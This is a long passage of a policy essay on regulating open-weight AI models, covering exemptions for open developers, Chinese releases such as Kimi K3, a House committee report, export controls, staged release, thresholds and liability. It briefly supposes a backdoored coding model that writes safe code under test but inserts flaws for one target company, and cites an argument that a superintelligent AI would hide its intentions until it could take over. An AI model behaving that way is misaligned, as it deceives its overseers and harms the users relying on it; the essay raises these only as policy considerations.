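Supporters often say that lighter rules for open models protect small developers, but some of the most important open developers are very large, including Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and a startup with a closed model gets no help from an open-source exemption. A legislature that wants to protect small companies can base the rule on size, as California did with its revenue threshold. The EU's 2026 amendments extended some concessions, such as simpler documentation and lower caps on fines, to companies with fewer than 750 employees and yearly turnover of up to €150 million. A small company can still publish a dangerous model, so size limits are better suited to paperwork requirements than to tests for severe risks.

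The argument that open developers already provide transparency is stronger, but it justifies exempting them from only some duties. It would be wasteful to make a university prepare a long technical file for businesses that can examine the model themselves. But most open-weight developers say little about their training data, and outsiders cannot determine it from the weights, so the EU is right to require a summary of that data from open developers too.

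The most persuasive reason for lighter treatment is that some duties, such as monitoring private copies, are impossible to meet once the weights are public. A law that requires them is a ban on open release, and legislators who want a ban should say so and defend it. But a developer can meet every duty that applies before publication, including a month of government tests. Legislators can excuse open developers from monitoring private copies and still require the tests. Rules that are stricter before release than after it would fit what an open developer can control.

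Publishing weights to escape a review, as critics fear companies will do, would cost most closed developers more than the review itself. Suppose a company expects to sell access to a model for a year at $500 million a month. A month-long review costs it at most $500 million. If it publishes the weights under a permissive licence and loses a third of its sales to other hosts, it loses $2 billion. But if it uses a licence that makes large hosts pay, as Moonshot did, and loses only 5% of its sales, publishing costs $300 million, which is less than the review. The EU makes this kind of escape harder by requiring a genuinely free licence, and rules it out entirely for models above the systemic-risk threshold. Because the White House has not published its framework, outsiders cannot tell whether a model with a licence like Moonshot's would count as open there.

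The incentive to publish weights also depends on how voluntary the review is. If companies could decline it without consequences, few would publish weights to avoid it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the review already works like a licence. The more it does, the more an open developer gains from the exemption, and the more officials give up by not testing open models, which they cannot later withdraw.

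## Open models released in other countries

If American officials had tested every open model that American companies planned to publish in 2026, they would still have had no say over Kimi K3, because Moonshot is a Chinese company. Critics of release rules conclude that national rules are futile. Their argument runs:

1. Companies abroad publish strong open weights.
2. A national rule binds only domestic companies.
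3. Anyone the rule was meant to stop can download a foreign model instead.
4. The rule therefore makes domestic companies less competitive and prevents no harm.

R Street, a think tank that favours limited regulation, asks in *Model Panic* whether restricting one provider controls an ability or only decides who can get it easily. Brookings adds the commercial worry that American rules penalising open weights would let other countries lead in open models.

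### Kimi K3 arrives

Moonshot launched K3 as a public hosted service on 16 July 2026. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for coding websites, the first Chinese model to do so, according to *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the open release of such a capable model.

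American officials responded within days. Besides the accusation that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 and the talk of sanctions, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) records proposals to ban open models by country of origin or to make companies label where a model came from. Startups and large technology companies protested, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The consultancy Trivium China observed that Beijing was moving to limit the spread of its models abroad just as Washington was moving to limit their spread in the United States.

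The idea of banning open-weight models was still under discussion after the summer, but it had not become much clearer. On 4 November, Meyers (2026) asked in *Where the Weight Lies* what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

### Would a national rule prevent nothing?

Strong open-weight models from abroad arrive some months after the best closed models. Stopping an American company from publishing a model as good as the best closed ones would therefore keep that level of ability from attackers for roughly those months, but blocking the release of one weaker than K3.1 Pro would usually prevent very little.

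The supply of foreign open models also depends partly on what American companies do. In 2024, US officials worried about American open models helping rival states. NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* noted that leading laboratories had already used the architecture and training process of Meta's Llama 2 to build models about as good as it. If American companies publish less and prevent more distillation, the next Chinese model may take longer to appear.

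A country's rules can also bind foreign companies that want customers there, as the EU's AI Act does, but they don't prevent a criminal from using a private copy of a foreign model.

The damage to competitiveness depends on the rule. A ban on publishing weights would leave the market for open models to foreign companies. A rule requiring a month of tests before publication would delay American developers, but the delay would matter less if customers value a model that has passed.

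People in China make a similar argument about American models. A senior engineer at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of Chinese models changes little for China's security. Most people lack the computing power to use the largest models dangerously, the engineer said, and the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. If each country treats the other's models as a reason not to act, neither will act, however dangerous the models become. The futility argument is therefore a good objection to one country acting alone, but it is also a reason for both to act together.

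### Four aims behind one ban

People who want to restrict Chinese models often have different aims, and banning American businesses from using them would serve some of these aims much better than others.

| Aim | What a ban on business use would achieve | A more direct measure |
|---|---|---|
| Keep dangerous abilities from criminals | Almost nothing | Tests before publication, which need the cooperation of the developer or its government |
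| Protect users from hidden flaws or censorship | A good deal, among companies that obey | Inspecting models and limiting their use in sensitive systems |
| Protect domestic AI companies | A good deal, at their customers' expense | Public support for American open models |
| Slow a rival state | A little, by reducing its companies' future income and influence | Controls on chips and distillation |

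In July, Amodei wrote that a ban would miss the threat from criminals because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. A ransomware gang would ignore a ban on commercial use. Amodei also thinks a ban would do little about a rival army. In the statement Anthropic published, he suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese developer trains in secret and gives only to the People's Liberation Army.

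The case for a ban is stronger when the worry is about the model itself rather than where data goes. A business that runs Alibaba's Qwen on American servers doesn't have to send its customers' data to China, but it still gets any flaw in the weights. A coding model could, for example, write safe programs in every test but insert a weakness when it detects a particular company's software. Chinese models also have some political discipline built into their weights, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, which matters more to a newspaper than to a warehouse. But weights from any country could have hidden flaws, so inspecting every model used in a power station would protect the public better than trusting all American models.

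### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, chaired by Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. In the page announcing it, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the Select Committee accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models.

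The committees opened their investigation in April and used three companies as case studies: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb uses customised Qwen models for customer support on infrastructure in the United States. These include an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day and a model used to summarise hundreds of thousands of support cases. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid a Chinese developer. The parts of the report that Bot Mutiny reviewed do not accuse any of the three companies of breaking the law.

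The House Homeland Security Committee lists five findings:

- American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of the use is hard to track.
- They choose the models for their price, their near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise them, and no American open model competes on both price and performance.
- Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply training data.
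- China publishes weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, and has begun to turn that dependence into income.
- The risks are growing, and ordinary tests may miss differences in how the models behave and how secure they are.

The evidence for wide use is fairly good, since the companies themselves supplied documents and briefings. But the committees call their three cases illustrative, so we can't tell from them how common such use is. The claim that China plans to earn money from free models has some support. Li Zixuan, a product director at the Chinese company Zhipu, said in 2025, "You need to expand the cake first and then take a bite of it." An ordinary software company might say the same, though, so the remark is weak evidence of a state plan.

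The chairmen compare the Chinese models to telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay for its removal. The chairmen warn that removing the models could likewise take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

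The comparison with Huawei probably overstates the difficulty of replacing a model. Replacing Huawei's equipment meant sending workers to phone masts. Airbnb could replace Qwen by customising another model and testing it, which takes effort but no new hardware. If the replacement were a closed model that cost five cents more per interaction, 80,000 interactions a day would add about $1.5 million a year. Airbnb could afford that, but a startup with thin margins might not be able to. Replacing the model would be harder for a company that had built its own products on it, or that didn't know one of its suppliers used it.

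The chairmen's recommendations include building an American alternative, finding out which models organisations are running, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit extraction from American models, and agreeing on lasting rules with allies. The chairmen would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record. These proposals are narrower than a general ban and fit the worry about hidden flaws fairly well, but they would do little to stop criminals.

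Support for an American alternative to Chinese open models was already growing. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026). *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the government to make safer open models a national priority. Meta and Amazon have since released strong open models. An American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but anyone could remove its refusals too.

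### Where controls still work

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, so they cannot keep a Chinese model out of the United States. American law has also left published weights uncontrolled. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The department's reason, quoted in the LessWrong post *The Open Weight Paradox*, was that the benefits of publishing without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". The government rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect, and Cheung and Wang found in August 2026 that nothing had replaced it. The June order against Anthropic worked because the company still controlled access to its models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls work only at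 the right chokepoints.

**Chips.** Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. He said it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. Restricting chip sales can therefore delay the next Chinese model, open or closed, but it doesn't affect models that are already public. The small gap in test scores also suggests that Chinese companies use the chips they have efficiently. American policy has been inconsistent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says that renewed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term, while members of Congress want to stop them renting advanced chips remotely. Schiffer's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (2026) argues that export controls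 can no longer determine who leads in AI.

A government can also regulate the cloud companies that host foreign models and order repositories such as Hugging Face to remove the files. But attackers can rent hardware in a country without such rules, and other sites can host the same files.

Rules on public procurement are easier to enforce, since a government can write conditions into its contracts. It could forbid Chinese models in air traffic control software and check that suppliers comply. But it is hard to know which models were used to make a product, since a contractor's programmers might use a coding tool without knowing which model it was built on.

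**Distillation.** To copy a closed model's skills, a company has to collect a great many of its answers. The model's developer can therefore look for accounts that ask systematic questions on a large scale and close them, and a government can punish the company behind them. If distillation currently cuts the lag of Chinese models from eight months to four, stopping it would give defenders four more months. But a competitor can spread its questions over thousands of accounts or buy answers from an intermediary, and it is hard to prove afterwards where a model's skills came from. Punishing the company also would not withdraw weights it has already released.

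### Why Beijing supports open weights, and how far

Chinese officials and scholars give several reasons for supporting open models. Cheung and Wang, drawing on Chinese documents, write that China is short of computing power and that open release lets developers around the world improve its models. Published weights also let Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the models directly. In July, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which promises to help developing countries get access to AI. The law professor Zhang Huibin argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards that come with them.

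Security is another reason for openness. Gu Lingyun of Beijing University told a roundtable at China's Supreme People's Court in May that open weights are "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". A Chinese ministry or bank that has the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access. But Gu also worried that nobody can recall published weights or see where altered copies go.

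In a speech on 17 July, the day after K3 was released, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for measures to "ensure security and controllability". Webster sees an unresolved tension between these aims, and thinks the government could certainly have stopped K3's release if it had found the risk unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a clampdown, because the state already watches China's internet closely. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to trigger one.

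Chinese scholars have proposed detailed limits. At the May roundtable, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would file with a regulator.
- Developers of frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls.
- Developers of core technology that bears on national security would in principle not publish it at all.

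The researcher Huang Li would forbid publishing any weights that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, this rule would ban the release of models like K3.

The Chinese government has been more cautious. In early July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. CNAS says the options went as far as barring public release. On 16 October, the Commerce and Science ministries published draft export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict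 exports of technology for finding software flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

The ministry called the revision routine and said it was aimed at no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Open-source exports would get simplified licences, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt, according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). By 22 October, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-media account cited in *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

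Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. The draft had not stopped Moonshot from publishing K3.1 Pro's weights earlier that month, even though the model is very good at hacking. Catherine Thorbecke, in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), concludes that Beijing is letting open releases continue while making clear that it can stop them. A simplified licence would fit that reading, because officials could grant one quickly this year and refuse it next year.

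Companies might also stop publishing their models for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max only as a service. Alibaba's managers and engineers reportedly disagreed about whether to publish more.

### Countries that build on other people's weights

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, appeared in October and treats the Chinese draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open weights. Such a turn would affect many governments. CNAS researchers have indexed 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. According to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by a co-author of that index, 50 of the projects are language models, and the developers of 40 of those disclose how they built them. Nineteen started from existing open weights, 17 started from scratch, and four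 did both, so 23 of the 40 rely at least partly on weights that somebody else published. Singapore's national programme, for example, built a recent model on Qwen.

If the leading developers stopped releasing open models, a health ministry that had trained one in its national language could keep using it. But the ministry could no longer switch to a better base model every few months, and its hospitals might have to use a 2026 model to defend themselves against attackers with 2028 models. The ministry could rent a stronger closed model, but it would then depend on a foreign company's prices and a foreign government's permission. IAPP's *A view from DC* quotes a Politico report that executives involved in a US programme to sell American AI abroad feared the June order against Anthropic would undercut the programme.

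Chinese open weights give other countries only partial independence, even while Chinese developers keep publishing them. Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns Europeans that adopting them uncritically replaces one dependency with another. An essay on Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment with which Chinese companies built telephone networks in poorer countries. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to recover some bargaining power over its network. Weights are easier to replace than a network, as long as several developers publish good ones. Countries that can't afford to train a frontier model could jointly pay for an open one, though they would still need chips from abroad.

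### Tests that both sides would accept

A country's rules cannot stop a developer in another country from releasing the first dangerous open model. An agreement between the countries with leading developers could, at least until a developer elsewhere caught up. The United States and China made a small start in September 2026 by setting up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. The British and American test of Kimi K3 also showed that foreign officials can examine a Chinese model before its weights are public, if the developer allows it.

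Both governments would first need to agree on what counts as dangerous, and hacking is the obvious place to start. The American review framework already includes tests for it, and China's commerce ministry cited software that writes and changes malicious code by itself as a reason for its draft controls. Concordia AI and Z.ai have worked together on a risk framework for open models, so some of the technical groundwork exists in China too.

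Testers would then have to measure the same thing. If an American team gave a model ten attempts at a simulated attack, with 100 million tokens for each, and a Chinese team gave it three attempts with ten million each, the first team could report that the model is dangerous and the second that it is harmless. A common standard would have to fix the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools and how hard testers try to remove the model's refusals. CNAS warns that without reliable measurements, a model that passes a badly set threshold would spread around the world.

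Neither country will readily show the other its unreleased models or its best hacking tests. Each could test its own companies' models and share only the results, but the other would have to trust those results. As a compromise, both could use an agreed set of simulated networks, with some kept secret until the day of the test, and let testers from a third country watch. Once an open model is released, anyone could repeat the test on it, so a government that had falsified a result would risk exposure. This would be too late to stop the release, but it would discourage cheating on later tests.

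Finally, each government would have to be able to stop a release that failed review. China probably could, but the United States might find it harder, because its review is voluntary and reportedly leaves out open models, and a court might treat a ban on publishing weights as a prior restraint on speech. Congress would probably have to give the government the power to block releases before American negotiators could promise that no American company would publish a model above an agreed level.

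## Conditional release: thresholds, stages and delays

An agreement to keep models above a certain level private would leave a developer with two choices, to publish or withhold. Most proposals for something in between combine thresholds, stages and delays. Under a threshold, the developer publishes the weights only if the model's danger stays below a set limit. Under staged release, the developer widens access in steps, as the evidence allows. A delay postpones publication until defences have caught up with what the model can do.

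Suppose an American company has finished a model called Heron. With its refusals removed, Heron takes over a simulated hospital network in four of ten attempts, while the best model with public weights succeeds in one. Heron is no better at biology than existing open models. It mostly exploits software flaws for which patches already exist. So far 60% of hospitals have installed those patches, and the company expects 90% to have them in four months.

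If the company has a threshold of three successes in ten, it keeps Heron's weights private no matter how long it waits. If it uses stages, it gives a few security teams access first and sees what they find. If it uses a delay, it publishes in about four months, provided the hospitals install the repairs on time.

Thresholds, stages and delays are easy to confuse. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service in July 2026, it had already promised to publish the weights by the 27th. Access widened in steps, but the second step did not depend on what Moonshot learned from the first.

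### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. In February 2019 it published only a small version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the full model "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", as CSET recounts. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, the intervals gave the company time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

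Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of creating hype and making its work harder to check. People who worked on AI policy were mostly pleased that a company was trying to set a norm.

The intervals between releases produced some evidence. In August, OpenAI reported research at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples. Programs for detecting machine-written text were right a little over 90% of the time, and OpenAI thought a useful detector would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. If 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, a detector that is 95% accurate catches 9,500 of them but also flags 49,500 posts by people. A detector that is 99.9% accurate catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990.

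OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model although detection had not caught up and the company expected it to become harder as models grew. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that motivated people could build such models without its help. More than five groups had already told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. One independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI's strategy, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers.

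The meaning of "staged" has changed since then. OpenAI published the weights of a larger model at each stage, so every step was permanent. Developers now usually mean widening access to a single model, from a few approved users to a public service and perhaps to downloadable weights. They can reverse these steps until the weights are published or leak. In 2022 Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

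### From hosted access to open weights

Thinking Machines Lab set out a staged release plan in July 2026. It would first offer a new model to a limited group through a hosted service, then to the public under monitoring. It would offer hosted fine-tuning after ordinary use but before releasing the weights.

Security teams use the early period to find and repair weaknesses. Approved defenders can then fine-tune the model into better tools, as the winning team did in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Approved safety researchers study the model's internal workings. Monitored public use shows the company what kinds of misuse to expect once the controls are gone.

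Hosted fine-tuning is the closest test of open-weight release because customers bring their own data and training methods, but this freedom also makes it riskier than an ordinary hosted service.

The steps do not have to end in publication. Thinking Machines has left open what evidence would justify the next step, how uncertainty should affect the decision, what should pause the process, and how to measure whether society's defences are ready, though it promises a more detailed framework. Under the present plan, security teams could get Heron immediately, but nobody could say when, or whether, the weights would be published.

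The company makes the final decision at every step, and it has reasons both to delay open release and to go ahead with it. It sells hosted fine-tuning through its Tinker platform, so it can earn money while a model stays at the hosted fine-tuning stage, but it also wants to be known for open models.

### Tiers of release

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wants outsiders to set the standard. Its paper *Beyond the Binary* proposes that a model's openness should depend on how safe its developer can show it to be. Most models would remain open. If a frontier model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could let only approved researchers download the weights, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. It could also offer a sandbox, a closed-off environment where researchers work with the model without receiving the weights. If none of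 these options were safe, the model would stay private.

Government safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The think tank recommends the UK institute's "safety case", in which a developer makes a precise claim and supports it with evidence and argument. Heron's developer might claim that no attacker with less than $1 million could use the model to hack a hospital whose software is up to date. Outside testers could then try to disprove the claim.

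If the institutes set the threshold at three successes in ten, the developer would release Heron only as a download for approved researchers or in a sandbox. Letting approved researchers download the weights is much riskier than it sounds. If 200 institutions receive them and each has a 1% chance of leaking them within a year, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. Even at 0.1% each, the chance is 18%. A sandbox avoids most of this risk and lets the developer withdraw the model later.

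Only developers currently decide whether to release a model, and Özcan and colleagues regard this as part of the problem. They expect the rules they propose to develop through both voluntary standards and binding law. The state would make the final decision only once a law let officials refuse a release.

### Weighing danger against resilience

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 makes the threshold depend on the world outside the model. Tse and colleagues consider four factors:

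- The deployment environment is where people will run the model, for what purpose and under what oversight.
- The threat source is whoever or whatever might cause harm, including attackers, human error and faults in the model.
- The enabling capability is the most dangerous help that a well-resourced attacker could get from the weights.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

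Tse and colleagues want developers to make one overall judgement instead of setting a separate threshold for each factor. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together "outpace" what resilience can absorb. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to publish in January and acceptable in May if resilience improved in between, so the rule combines a threshold with a delay.

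The judgement puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights, because the risk is broadly acceptable even with the safeguards removed. In the yellow zone, it restricts access or releases the model in stages. In the red zone, it suspends the release. A change in the form of release also requires new tests, so Heron's developer could not rely only on the results from its hosted service to publish the weights.

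Heron probably belongs in the yellow zone now and might reach the green zone in four months. But the rule has no scale for comparing four successful attacks in ten with repairs at 90% of hospitals, so two careful people could apply it and disagree. Tse and colleagues accept that different organisations will reach different conclusions about the same model.

It is also unclear whose resilience should count. Suppose 90% of American hospitals have installed the repairs, but only 30% of hospitals in a poorer country have. The company can't publish weights in one country alone. Waiting until the least prepared country is ready might take years, but releasing the weights once the company's own country is ready exposes people elsewhere to a risk they had no say in.

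Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows how the yellow zone can work in practice. The company says it let approved security partners test the model first, then widened access, and released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. The stages gave defenders some time but did not remove the danger. Ament and colleagues later used GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox's published fixes into working attacks. The framework leaves the final decision to the developer, although a government could intervene under its laws.

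### A schedule in return for antitrust protection

These proposals mostly restrain companies that want to publish their models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, would also pressure companies that prefer to keep theirs closed.

Leading American laboratories want Congress to create an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect them from liability when they cooperate on security threats such as theft and distillation. Fear of antitrust cases may already limit such cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public, and an essay on Lawfare suggests they may have done so because they worried about regulators. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support a bill intended to stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate security cooperation.

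The Manhattan Institute proposes offering laboratories protection on the condition that they publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each version has passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are currently voluntary and irregular, so businesses can't plan around them and often choose Chinese models.

If Heron passed its evaluation, the company would have to publish it or another capable version, even if selling access would earn more, but it could keep Heron private if the model failed. A fixed schedule could conflict with a delay, though. If the release date came after two months, with a quarter of hospitals still exposed, evaluating the model alone would miss the problem.

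In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the laboratories' request for an exemption from competition law a "ruse". If companies can already cooperate lawfully on safety, Congress would be weakening that law in return for open models, which it could encourage in other ways.

Under this trade, the company decides whether to claim the protection. If it does, the independent evaluators can stop a release, so it matters a lot who appoints them.

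| Proposal | Heron now | Heron in four months, with repairs at 90% of hospitals | Who holds the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages that depend on evidence | Approved security teams use it through the company's service | Wider access, and perhaps public weights | The company |
| Tiers based on outside standards | Approved researchers only | Public weights only if the developer can show that release is safe | The company, until a law gives officials the power to refuse |
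| Danger weighed against resilience | Restricted or staged access | Probably public weights, if American hospitals are the measure | The company |
| Scheduled publication in return for antitrust protection | Private until it passes an evaluation | Public weights for Heron or another capable version, if it has passed and the date has come | The company until it joins, then the evaluators |

The proposals agree fairly well about Heron today, and none would put its weights online before further checks. They differ much more about what happens in four months, when the company might still be studying its records under one proposal but have a duty to publish under another.

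### When a stranger modifies the model

The Manhattan Institute's safe harbour concerns antitrust law, so it would not protect a developer from a hospital's lawsuit after an attack. Suppose the company publishes Heron, and a stranger spends $300 removing its refusals and posts the altered copy. A gang uses that copy to shut down a hospital, which loses $20 million. The gang is liable, but the police may never find it, and the stranger may be anonymous or have no money. The hospital's lawyers will therefore seriously consider suing the company.

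In an ordinary American negligence case, the hospital would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to the harm. The company would blame the stranger and the gang. The hospital could reply that what both did was foreseeable, since people routinely remove refusals from open models, and that courts sometimes hold a careless party responsible for a crime it should have expected.

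Tse and colleagues say it is "not yet settled" who bears responsibility in such cases. They say the EU's code of practice treats someone who modifies a model as its provider if the changes significantly affect the model's abilities or systemic risk. Removing a model's refusals could arguably do that, but it takes far less computing power than the EU's threshold for modifiers. AI Frontiers objects that open developers above a legal threshold face uncertain liability with no clear way to comply.

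A different safe harbour could address this. Public Knowledge (2024), an American advocacy group, discussed a "certification and testing safe harbor" for open models under product liability law. In one possible version, a developer that passed a certified worst-case test and published the results would not be liable for changes that others later made to the model. It would lose the protection if it had hidden a bad result.

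Heron's developer would then know its legal position before publishing. But the hospital would have to bear its own $20 million loss, unless the law also required insurance or set up a compensation fund. A developer would also have less reason to look for dangers outside the official test. Legislators could preserve some of that incentive by limiting the protection to the dangers the test covers.

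### Who says a stage is complete?

A company that certifies its own release stages can declare them complete early when it feels pressure from a competitor. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested a neutral "staged release board", or federal auditors. A neutral body would choose who gets early access, so testers would not fear losing it if they reported embarrassing results. It could also certify that a stage was complete, but without legal authority it could not hold back a company that ignored it. The American government's voluntary review has no such authority. An August 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that the review should cover open models, because a company's duty to reduce risks should not depend on its business decision about whether to release the weights.

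A month of monitored use without serious misuse is weak evidence that a model is safe to publish. Few people will use a service that keeps records to plan a serious attack if they expect to download the same model a month later. Worst-case tests and the share of hospitals that have installed security fixes are better measures for whoever certifies a stage, because criminals can't make the results look better by waiting.

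### When a rival publishes first

Suppose a foreign company publishes an equally capable model one month into Heron's planned four-month delay. The first month still helped hospitals, but the remaining three give them very little protection, while Heron's developer loses customers. If the developer thinks there is an even chance of this, the expected protection from its four-month delay is two and a half months (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4).

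A fixed threshold would keep Heron private even though anyone could download an equally capable model. A company that judged Heron by what it added to existing open models, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling, could publish it immediately. Özcan and colleagues call this kind of comparison a "moving target".

Conversation was enough to persuade Leahy in 2019, when he had no product to sell, but companies in 2026 would need an agreement. The Lawfare essay says an antitrust safe harbour could permit pauses at agreed safety thresholds, among other things. An agreement among American companies would stop them from racing each other, but it would not bind Moonshot. Companies could also use it as a pretext to keep a cheap competitor off the market, so a public authority would need to approve the reason for a pause and set an end date.

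### Setting a threshold before the evidence exists

Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set out thresholds specific to open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* proposes that governments act early, without evidence, only if the first warning would come too late. The essay argues that a takeover by superintelligent AI meets this condition, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready, but that criminal hacking with open weights does not.

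The test is useful, but its result for hacking depends on how bad the first attacks are. A few break-ins at poorly defended companies would give governments time to restrict the next model, but a simultaneous attack on hundreds of hospitals might not. By the same reasoning, a threshold for biological weapons needs to be set in advance, because the first warning could be an epidemic.

AI Frontiers objects that legal thresholds create a "regulatory cliff", where a small difference between models brings a large difference in duties. Chance makes this worse. A model with a true success rate of exactly 30% has about a 35% chance of succeeding at least four times in ten attempts, and so appearing to exceed a limit of three. With 100 attempts, its chance of reaching 40 successes is only about 2%. Staged release also helps, since a model just above the threshold could be released first to approved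 users instead of being banned.

A government could also set a provisional threshold that lapses after a year unless officials publish evidence for keeping it. If the threshold proved too strict, as OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 probably was, the developer could still release the model late, but officials could tighten a loose threshold only for later models.
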